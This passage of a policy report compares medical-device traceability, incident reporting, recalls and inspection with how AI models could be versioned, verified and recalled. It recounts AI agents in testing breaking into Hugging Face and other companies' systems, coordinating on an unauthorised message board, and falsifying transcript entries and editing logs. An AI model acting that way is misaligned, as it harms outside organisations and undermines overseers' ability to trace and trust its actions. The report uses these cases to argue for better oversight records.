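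A checker could repeat the training, but would need the exact starting weights, the data in order, the code and all the settings. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different results, both valid. Even with the same inputs, *OVIG* (2026) notes, an honest repeat may not match exactly, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. Repeating the training would also take as much computation as the original run.

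Checking only parts of the training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and records which data it used between them. The checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and sees whether the result is close to the next snapshot. The AI Act doesn't require developers to keep these intermediate snapshots.

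*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that records a compact summary of the weights before and after each update, instead of a full snapshot. The software also records a hash of the data, links the entries in a signed chain, and repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. It would catch a single falsified update only about 1% of the time, but the chance of catching at least one rises to 63% for 100 false updates (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% for 500. The system could therefore miss a very brief manipulation, but in the trials it almost always caught data changes on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

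In the largest trial, which used a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It can show whether a document was in the training data, but showing that it wasn't requires the developer to disclose all the data to the checker. The protected program that writes the records runs on the developer's own machines, and the fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with it. A regulator might not want to rely on that assumption if the developer has a strong incentive to hide something.

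*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the idea to outsourced fine-tuning. The supplier seals its records before the customer picks random steps to check, so the supplier can't prepare only those steps. In one trial on a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuning an adapter took 363 seconds and the check took about 145, including loading the model. The method would suit the sepsis company if it paid someone else to adapt a model.

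A zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a calculation was correct, even if the checker doesn't trust the developer's machines, and it does so without revealing the data or weights. But these proofs can take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

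Their own system lets a developer prove only what score a particular set of weights achieves on a test, without showing the weights to anyone. The developer first locks in the weights with a cryptographic commitment, and an auditor then chooses the test questions. For the main calculations in a model with 13 billion weights, making the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The proof covers a version of the model with rounded weights, so someone would still have to show that this version behaves like the one on sale.

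This could help with the test results, the weakest part of a model's file, though it does nothing to establish what data the developer used. A notified body could choose its own sepsis questions and get a reliable score from an American developer that refuses to hand over its weights.

No trial described here comes close to proving a frontier training run. Liu and Sharma call theirs the first practical system to certify the training of a language model with billions of weights, but Heron, a fairly ordinary 70-billion-weight model, would be 35 times as large as their biggest example. They also cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Even if the cost of a proof falls far enough, developers would have to start recording before the first training step, because nobody can reconstruct missing entries from the finished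 weights.

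## Surveillance after release, incident reports and recall

An infusion pump can match its technical file exactly and still have a fault that appears only after two years of use. Device law therefore requires the manufacturer to keep looking for faults, report the serious ones by fixed deadlines, and correct them in products it has already sold. The UDI connects these steps if hospitals record it. AI developers now have reporting deadlines much like those for devices, but none of the main rules clearly requires them to name the exact model version.

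### From a complaint to a recall

The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to update the technical file with what they learn under their surveillance plans. They must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. These reports cover device families, so the relevant code is the Basic UDI-DI. Each report gives the number of units sold and an estimate of how many people use them, because 20 failures among 1,000 pumps are far more worrying than 20 among 100,000.

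A serious incident is one that caused, or could have caused, a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer must report it as soon as a link with the device is reasonably possible. Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87* gives the manufacturer at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. If the manufacturer doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send an incomplete report and follow up.

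Article 27 requires the manufacturer to use the UDI in incident reports. An authority can then tell whether pumps that failed in Graz and Lyon were the same version, and perhaps the same batch. Until EUDAMED's incident module opens, the reports go to national systems.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal, which is not yet law, would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days. Before the MDR, manufacturers already had 30 days for incidents that didn't involve death or serious deterioration, according to the consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX.

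Manufacturers must file a trend report when less serious problems become significantly more frequent or severe and could change the balance of benefits and risks. Suppose the pump's technical file lists an expected rate of two false alarms a month for every 1,000 pumps. The manufacturer then expects 10 a month from its 5,000 pumps, but one month it hears of 19. If false alarms occur independently and the underlying rate has not changed, chance would produce 19 or more in about one month out of 140.

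The UDI-DIs show that 11 of the 19 false alarms came from the 1,000 pumps with the newer battery, which were expected to produce two. Chance would produce 11 or more about once in 120,000 months. The other 4,000 pumps produced the expected eight. Without these version codes, the manufacturer would have a mildly suspicious total and wouldn't know which pumps to examine.

Once the manufacturer finds the cause, it can update the software, replace a part, restrict how people use the pump, or recall it. These are all known in device law as field safety corrective actions, and the manufacturer must normally tell the authorities before starting one. It also sends customers a field safety notice. Under Article 89, the notice must include the relevant UDIs, explain the risk without understating it, and tell users what to do. The same article requires the manufacturer to inform the authorities before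 altering a suspect device in a way that could affect the search for the cause.

Corrective action sometimes leaves the device in use. Removing a pacemaker requires surgery, which may be more dangerous than a battery with a small chance of failing early, so doctors may leave it in and check the patient more often. They still need to know which patients have the affected version.

### What changes when hospitals scan the code

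Under Scan4Safety, a programme that began at six English NHS sites in 2016, staff scan barcodes for products, patients and locations, so the hospital has a record of what it used, on whom and where. Leeds Teaching Hospitals deals with about 500 recalls a year. According to Scan4Safety's *The evidence*, its average time to recall a product fell from 8.33 days to less than 35 minutes.

That is more than 340 times faster, but it is weak evidence of how much scanning alone achieved. According to HFMA's *Barcode scanning improves safety and efficiency*, the figure comes from the trust itself. It compares the trust before and after scanning, so other changes at Leeds may have contributed. Lichtner (2026) studied how one demonstrator site experienced the adoption of the standards, but did not compare it with hospitals that hadn't adopted them.

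The trust also estimates that it will save more than £84,400 a year on recalls. Over 500 recalls, that is about £169 each, which pays for a few hours of staff time. So most of the original eight days was probably spent waiting, for instance for a ward to search its cupboards and reply. The delay still mattered because a faulty product could stay in use in the meantime.

A UDI is useful for tracing only if someone scans it. Scan4Safety's *From demonstrator sites to a standard approach* reports that about 40% of English NHS trusts scan products and devices to the point of care. At other trusts, a hip joint may arrive with a valid UDI that never gets into the patient's electronic record. If the batch turned out to be faulty, staff would have to search operation notes or stickers in paper files.

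The United States has had similar trouble. In a demonstration funded by the FDA, the hospital group Mercy created prototype UDIs for coronary stents, scanned them at the point of use, and linked them to patients' clinical records. This showed that the link was technically possible, but not that it made patients safer. Federal certification rules have since required electronic record systems to be able to store the UDIs of implants, but a hospital can still leave the field empty.

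Insurance claims could fill some of the gaps because they follow a patient from one hospital to another. But a standard US claim records that someone received a pacemaker, not which one. In 2017 the inspector general of the US health department found that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, had paid about $1.5 billion for some 73,000 patients' care related to seven heart devices that had been recalled or had failed prematurely. The claims didn't identify the devices, so auditors had to work out these figures laboriously, and they recommended adding the device identifier to the claim form. In 2023 a federal advisory committee advised against adopting a new claims standard that had room for the identifier.

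For AI, recording the version should be easier, because software can do it without anyone using a scanner. The German sepsis company could log the model snapshot and the system prompt version with every warning. If the American developer later found a fault in that snapshot, the German company could list the affected patients with one search. Without such a log, even a perfect public register of snapshots wouldn't help the company find those patients.

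### Reporting deadlines for AI

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines, which the law firm act legal sets out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The table compares these deadlines with those in the device rules and two US state laws.

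| | Devices (MDR) | Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Serious injury | 10 days if unexpected, otherwise 15 | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shortest limit | 2 days, for a serious public health threat | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, for the same risk |
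| How the report identifies the product | UDI | "The model involved" | No specific field | No specific field |

The Code's limits of 2, 10 and 15 days closely resemble those for devices. The resemblance is even clearer in a draft form for a related duty, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), which is for high-risk AI systems. The form has a field for the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", although the AI Act's own term is "provider".

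The Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. After the first report, the provider sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the available evidence. A root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can come later. Providers must keep these documents for at least five years, half the minimum for a device's technical file.

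The state laws are narrower, because they cover only "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California counts theft of weights or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows such a risk has increased. A chatbot that gave one patient a fatal dose would normally fall outside all of these.

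New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer knows facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has not reached a firm conclusion. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting.

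### Which reports must name the version

The Code comes closest, but its phrase "the model involved" is loose. The Commission defines a model broadly, so a provider could apparently satisfy the wording without naming the snapshot. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template's fields as matching the Code's requirements.

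The European Union already asks for more precision in another document, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where providers fill in "Versioned model name(s)" and give a unique identifier for each model or version. The same field would be at least as useful in an incident report.

California and New York both require reporting systems that collect the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model (the California text is on Counsel Stack, a legal research site). A developer can name the model snapshot in the description, but neither statute requires it. Both laws also exempt the reports from public records requests and provide for anonymised annual summaries, so a hospital couldn't look up incidents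 involving the snapshot it uses.

Members of the public can also submit reports. In California, they use a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A chatbot user would usually know only the brand name, so the office would need the developer's logs to identify the version.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026). The state may ask for more, as a September order from the governor gave agencies until 16 November to recommend, among other things, how to expand incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A field for the model version would be one of the easiest additions to these reports.

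The lack of a shared code would cause trouble even if everyone reported on time. Suppose the German company's software misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies. The company reports the death under the MDR, using its software's UDI. If the American developer learns that its model may have contributed, it sends the AI Office a separate report naming the model. Unless both reports identify the model snapshot, officials may not realise that they concern the same fault, or be able to find other products that use that snapshot.

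### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release.

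OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was very fast because OpenAI controlled every server involved and still had the old snapshot.

Users had much less precise records. Over those few days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could mean the old model, the new one, or the new one with a revised system prompt. A saved conversation from 28 April might have come from the updated model or the restored one. If a user had made a harmful decision after talking to ChatGPT that day, the model's name and the date wouldn't have shown which version gave the advice. OpenAI might have been able to find out from its internal logs.

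Restoring the old model also did not correct the advice people had already received. The manufacturer of a medical product would have to consider whether to contact those patients, and for that it would need a record of which version gave each answer.

### Telling agents apart after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The two companies took several days to trace the attack to those agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

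If the Code's five-day limit ran from that discovery, a report would have been due by 25 July. California's law is less clear. Without a death or injury, the break-in might have been reportable only under the clause on models that deceive their developers.

A model name would have been nearly useless for reconstructing which agent did what. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers, or about 665 agents, ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

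The investigators could tell the agents apart mainly because OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run. Each transcript identified one run, much as a serial number identifies one pacemaker among others of the same model. To test how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages. For another six, they identified a likely or certain author but not the action, and they couldn't trace the last one.

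They needed nearly the whole collection to do this. OpenAI had chosen an earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A company that hands over only the records it considers relevant may therefore unintentionally leave out most of an incident.

The names agents chose for themselves were a less reliable guide. One agent took the name PHASEONE10841 from its assigned task, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a joint project until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned that it referred to an agent. A code that the developer assigned at the start of each run, as Chan and colleagues propose for AI instances, would have prevented this confusion.

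The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in the date of a web response. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them from the surrounding ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Recording the time of each action from the start would have made these estimates unnecessary.

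Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Device rules offer little help here, because a pump doesn't tamper with its own event log. Developers of AI agents need to keep at least one record that the agents can't change.

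After the incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal model and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible way to contain it, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from questioning the main model they were investigating. Device law protects suspect samples, which suggests a compromise in which a developer could take a model out of use but keep an unaltered copy for approved investigators to test under supervision.

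### Recalling a model when copies remain

When only the developer holds the weights, it can stop the model almost at once, as OpenAI did with its research model. The harder problem may be the loss to its customers. Suppose a snapshot behind the German company's software starts missing an extra 5% of sepsis cases. If the developer switches it off overnight, hospitals also lose warnings for the cases it still catches. It may be safer to tell hospitals about the fault, have staff check patients more often, and replace the snapshot once the company has tested another. Manufacturers make similar choices when they leave a faulty pacemaker in place.

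A developer also has to reach every service that runs its model. For example, a withdrawal notice for a Claude snapshot would have to list the name each cloud service gives it. According to Moses, California's September order also asked for recommendations on kill switches. A kill switch could stop a model running on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, but not a copy on someone else's computer.

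The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Heron, the invented model that sometimes gives the adult dose of a painkiller for a child, is an example. Its laboratory can remove the file and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will go on working. A pump manufacturer that writes to 400 hospitals and receives 380 replies knows which 20 to call, but Heron's laboratory has no list of users, so it can't tell how many have replaced the faulty version.

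A notice can still reduce the number of faulty copies in use. Hugging Face could display it on Heron's page and the pages of all models that list Heron as an ancestor. Groups that repackage models could replace their versions, and persuading the few largest to do so would help a lot. Companies that sell products based on Heron would have a strong reason to act, especially where they are legally responsible for safety.

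The notice would have to identify the faulty snapshot, give the hash of its file and list known derivatives to be useful. Even so, it might not reach the makers of PracticeMate, the product in the earlier example that runs a distant descendant of Heron. They don't know that their model is related to Heron, so they would have no reason to read the notice.

The laboratory could partly solve this by publishing a test for the fault. Anyone with a medical model could ask it for a child's dose 100 times, in different words. If the model gives a wrong dose in 5% of answers, independently each time, the test has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). At an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to 63%, so a clean result wouldn't prove that a model was safe. But the test can be used even if nobody recorded the model's ancestry. It could even find the fault in a model trained on Heron's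 answers without using its weights. Neither device law nor the AI rules require a notice to include such a test.

Publishing the test wouldn't suit every fault. If a model could help someone make a weapon, criminals could use the published questions to get that help. The developer would instead have to give the test privately to authorities, hosting companies and the businesses most likely to run the model.

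Theft leaves the fewest options, because the people who hold the copies will not cooperate. A notice with the file's hash could help cloud companies and model-sharing sites recognise an unaltered copy, and investigators could look for fingerprints in altered ones. The notice would matter most to the people the thieves might harm. If the stolen model is good at breaking into computer networks, for example, hospitals and banks need to know what it can do while they still have time to repair their systems.

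## Who inspects the records, and what inspection costs

Companies write most of these records about themselves, so somebody else has to check them. For higher-risk devices, a notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays does this. For general-purpose AI models in the EU, the AI Office does. It has had enforcement powers since August 2026 but has only a few dozen people to check the most capable models.

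### A notified body at work

When the manufacturer of a hospital infusion pump applies for a certificate, auditors visit the company and sometimes its suppliers to see whether the quality system works as described. They might take a finished pump from the warehouse, ask for its production record, and trace that record back to the tests on the pump's motor. Other specialists review the technical files. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

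In a survey for the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device regulations, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports in the applications they receive are incomplete or inaccurate.

The EU had 51 notified bodies for the MDR in October 2025. Each had to satisfy its national authority and a joint team of Commission and national experts, a process that took 1,041 days on average. Manufacturers are the notified bodies' customers, so a strict body risks losing business to a lenient one. National authorities supervise the bodies partly to prevent this, but the Commission found that they still interpret the rules differently.

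### How PIP passed its inspections

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants around the world. Its approved design used medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. They never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. The paperwork looked sound because it described an implant that PIP had mostly stopped making.

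In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and discovered the fraud. By then several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Checking the purchase records might have exposed PIP much earlier. A factory that made 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, would need 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices showed only five tonnes of the approved kind, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

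### What the court said, and which rules followed

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the old device directive had required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15, 2017), the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. This left a gap, because an auditor who gives notice and never looks at the purchase records is unlikely to find such evidence.

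The court also said that notified bodies' work serves to protect patients, but left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

In 2013 the Commission recommended an unannounced audit at least every three years and tightened the designation and supervision of notified bodies. The MDR made unannounced audits compulsory, though only once every five years. Auditors must test samples from the production line or the finished stock. For class III devices, they must also check important materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of devices made. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

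The quantity check is useful because it compares two records that a dishonest company would have to falsify consistently, and a supplier also holds one of them. For an AI model, an inspector could compare the training compute reported in the provider's documentation with a cloud company's bills.

### What the stricter rules have cost

The Commission's evaluation covers the period from 2017 to the end of 2024 and scores the device regulations in five areas. Surveillance after sale received a positive score. The other four, including notified bodies, the functioning of the market and simplification, received negative scores.

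The European Commission reports no major safety crisis since the new rules came in. National authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples, and manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024. But the Commission can't tell whether devices became less safe or manufacturers became more likely to report incidents, partly because most devices on sale had been approved under the old directives.

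The table shows average costs for two common kinds of MDR certificate. Manufacturers supplied the full costs, which include staff, documents and clinical data, while the fees come from a survey of notified bodies.

| | Full cost to the manufacturer | Notified body's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system, first certificate | €642,000 | €43,000 |
| Quality system, latest certificate | €883,000 | €49,000 |
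| Product, first certificate | €617,000 | €76,000 |
| Product, latest certificate | €386,000 | €68,000 |
| Quality system, yearly upkeep | €73,000 | €23,000 |
| Product, yearly upkeep | €49,000 | €17,000 |

Inspectors' fees make up only 6–18% of the cost of obtaining a certificate. Most of the money goes to producing the evidence, so lower fees would save manufacturers fairly little. These averages are rough because the figure for a first product certificate comes from 14 manufacturers and the two surveys may not cover the same companies.

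The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) calls compliance costs disproportionate and says they fall particularly on small firms and makers of niche devices. Large manufacturers paid 165% more than smaller ones for their latest quality system certificate, but the data don't show what share of each group's budget the certificate took.

The evidence on lost products is mixed. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, to the new rules. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals reported shortages in the previous three years. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before stopping supply if this could endanger patients. The Commission counted only 40 such warnings, and about a third of them involved devices with no alternative.

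The Commission says it can't credibly estimate how many devices left the market because of the regulations alone. Nobody had a reliable count of the devices on sale beforehand, and the pandemic and supply problems also affected availability. Its public consultation wasn't representative, since people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Because it lacked data, the Commission also did not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the costs.

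A million euros is a small part of what a frontier developer spends on a new model, but the same bill could stop a small company from selling a fine-tuned model. An AI regime that copied device certification would therefore need a much lighter process for downstream modifiers.

### The AI Office as inspector

General-purpose models don't need a certificate from a notified body. The AI Office supervises their providers directly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or the AI Act's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,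 whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office moved to formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

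On 11 September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. A regulator would need a list of those versions before it could recall a model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about tests in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

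Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers models still in testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks.

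So far, the AI Office has mostly read what the company chose to write, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP. A company can be fined for supplying false information, but only if somebody notices that it is false. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups say they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

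Outside assessors could help. The AI Office can appoint independent experts from the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. The Code of Practice also expects providers of models with systemic risk to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. Like notified bodies, those evaluators depend on the company they assess for access and often for payment, but no national authority designates and supervises them.

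The AI Office has few staff of its own. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. Notified bodies have the equivalent of more than 1,500 full-time staff on administration alone, but they handle thousands of certificates. The AI Office has a few dozen providers to watch, about one for each member of the evaluation unit. Whether this is enough staff depends on how much checking each provider needs. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

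The office has also opened a whistleblower tool. A similar tool might have exposed PIP, since many employees must have known about the gel. Downstream companies have a complaints channel too, which the European Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The German sepsis company could use it if its American supplier withheld the documentation the AI Act entitles it to.

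Inspectors could conduct the equivalent of an unannounced audit by opening an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers they receive with those of the model the provider submitted for evaluation. The provider wouldn't know which customer was the inspector. The comparison would reveal whether the provider had substituted a different model, but not whether it had misreported how the model was trained.

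### Device reviews and model releases

A new device certificate covering both the quality system and the product takes 13 to 24 months in most cases. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released GPT-6 Sol 88 days later, on 22 September. At that pace, OpenAI would release four to eight newer models while one application was pending.

The comparison is a little unfair to notified bodies, because manufacturers account for about half the time. A developer that answered every question immediately might wait 6 to 12 months, but it would still make two to four releases in that time. Reviewers could keep up only if they approved the developer's methods and a range of future changes, as they do with a change control plan, or if they tested a few dangerous abilities instead of examining the whole file.

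### The American dispute over approval

In 2026, the United States was debating whether the government should approve frontier models at all. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because the model could find and exploit security holes across the digital economy. By early May, the White House was reportedly considering an order on vetting new models. Some officials wanted a process like the FDA's for drugs, with independent testing under government supervision before release.

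Daniel Lyons, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), argues that AI models differ from drugs because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a model's behaviour depends on a nearly infinite range of inputs. He doubts that officials could certify a model as safe if developers can't eliminate hallucinations from their own models. He also expects approval costs to protect large companies from competition by start-ups. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model without a mandate, and Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits to encourage such restraint.

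President Trump's order of 2 June set up voluntary evaluations and stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the restriction too complex to enforce and shut both models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter limits.

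At the government's request, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. It received clearance for a general launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives these dates and adds that the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it.

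Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that this approach may be worse than an "FDA for AI". He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and open to political abuse, but the FDA must at least give technical reasons tied to specific risks, under a law that limits its powers. Developers of frontier models had no public standard to meet, and the government relied on verbal evidence when it restricted Fable. Londoño wants Congress to set narrow rules covering only significant risks.

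The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also objects to secret licensing, but it accepts that the government may need to stop a dangerous model. It suggests that Congress could grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Developers would not need approval for every release. The Ada Lovelace Institute study described earlier goes further and would require developers of the most capable models to prove that those models are safe before sale, as makers of high-risk devices must.

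Lyons's confidence in self-restraint looks less justified after the summer's incidents. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a Google model accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But these incidents also add little to the case for approval, because they happened during testing, before any decision about release.

### Keeping a register without requiring a licence

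Most objections to approval have little force against record-keeping. A wheelchair has a UDI, a technical file and an entry in EUDAMED, although no notified body approves it. The AI Act similarly requires providers to document their models but not to get permission before releasing them. A developer could register a snapshot on the day it goes on sale, so registration wouldn't delay the release. Registration also wouldn't certify that the model was safe.

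Registration would also cost far less than certification. The Commission has no overall figure for the cost of registering devices, but its consultations suggest that entering them in national databases as well as EUDAMED takes a manufacturer several working days a year. A certificate costs hundreds of thousands of euros, mainly because of the evidence needed to get it.

Londoño's worry about arbitrary power applies at least partly to a register. An official with a current list of frontier models and their owners could more easily pressure a company. A law could reduce the danger by making the basic entries public and limiting what the government may do with the rest.

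A register still needs inspectors, since PIP committed fraud despite having both approval and tidy records. But inspection can come after release. The AI Office could inspect a random sample of entries each year, as auditors do with technical files, and focus on claims it can check against someone else's records.

Records can't stop a dangerous model before people have it. This matters most for published weights, which nobody can recall. The case for approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models that could give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or building weapons. A government could require approval for those alone and still register the others.
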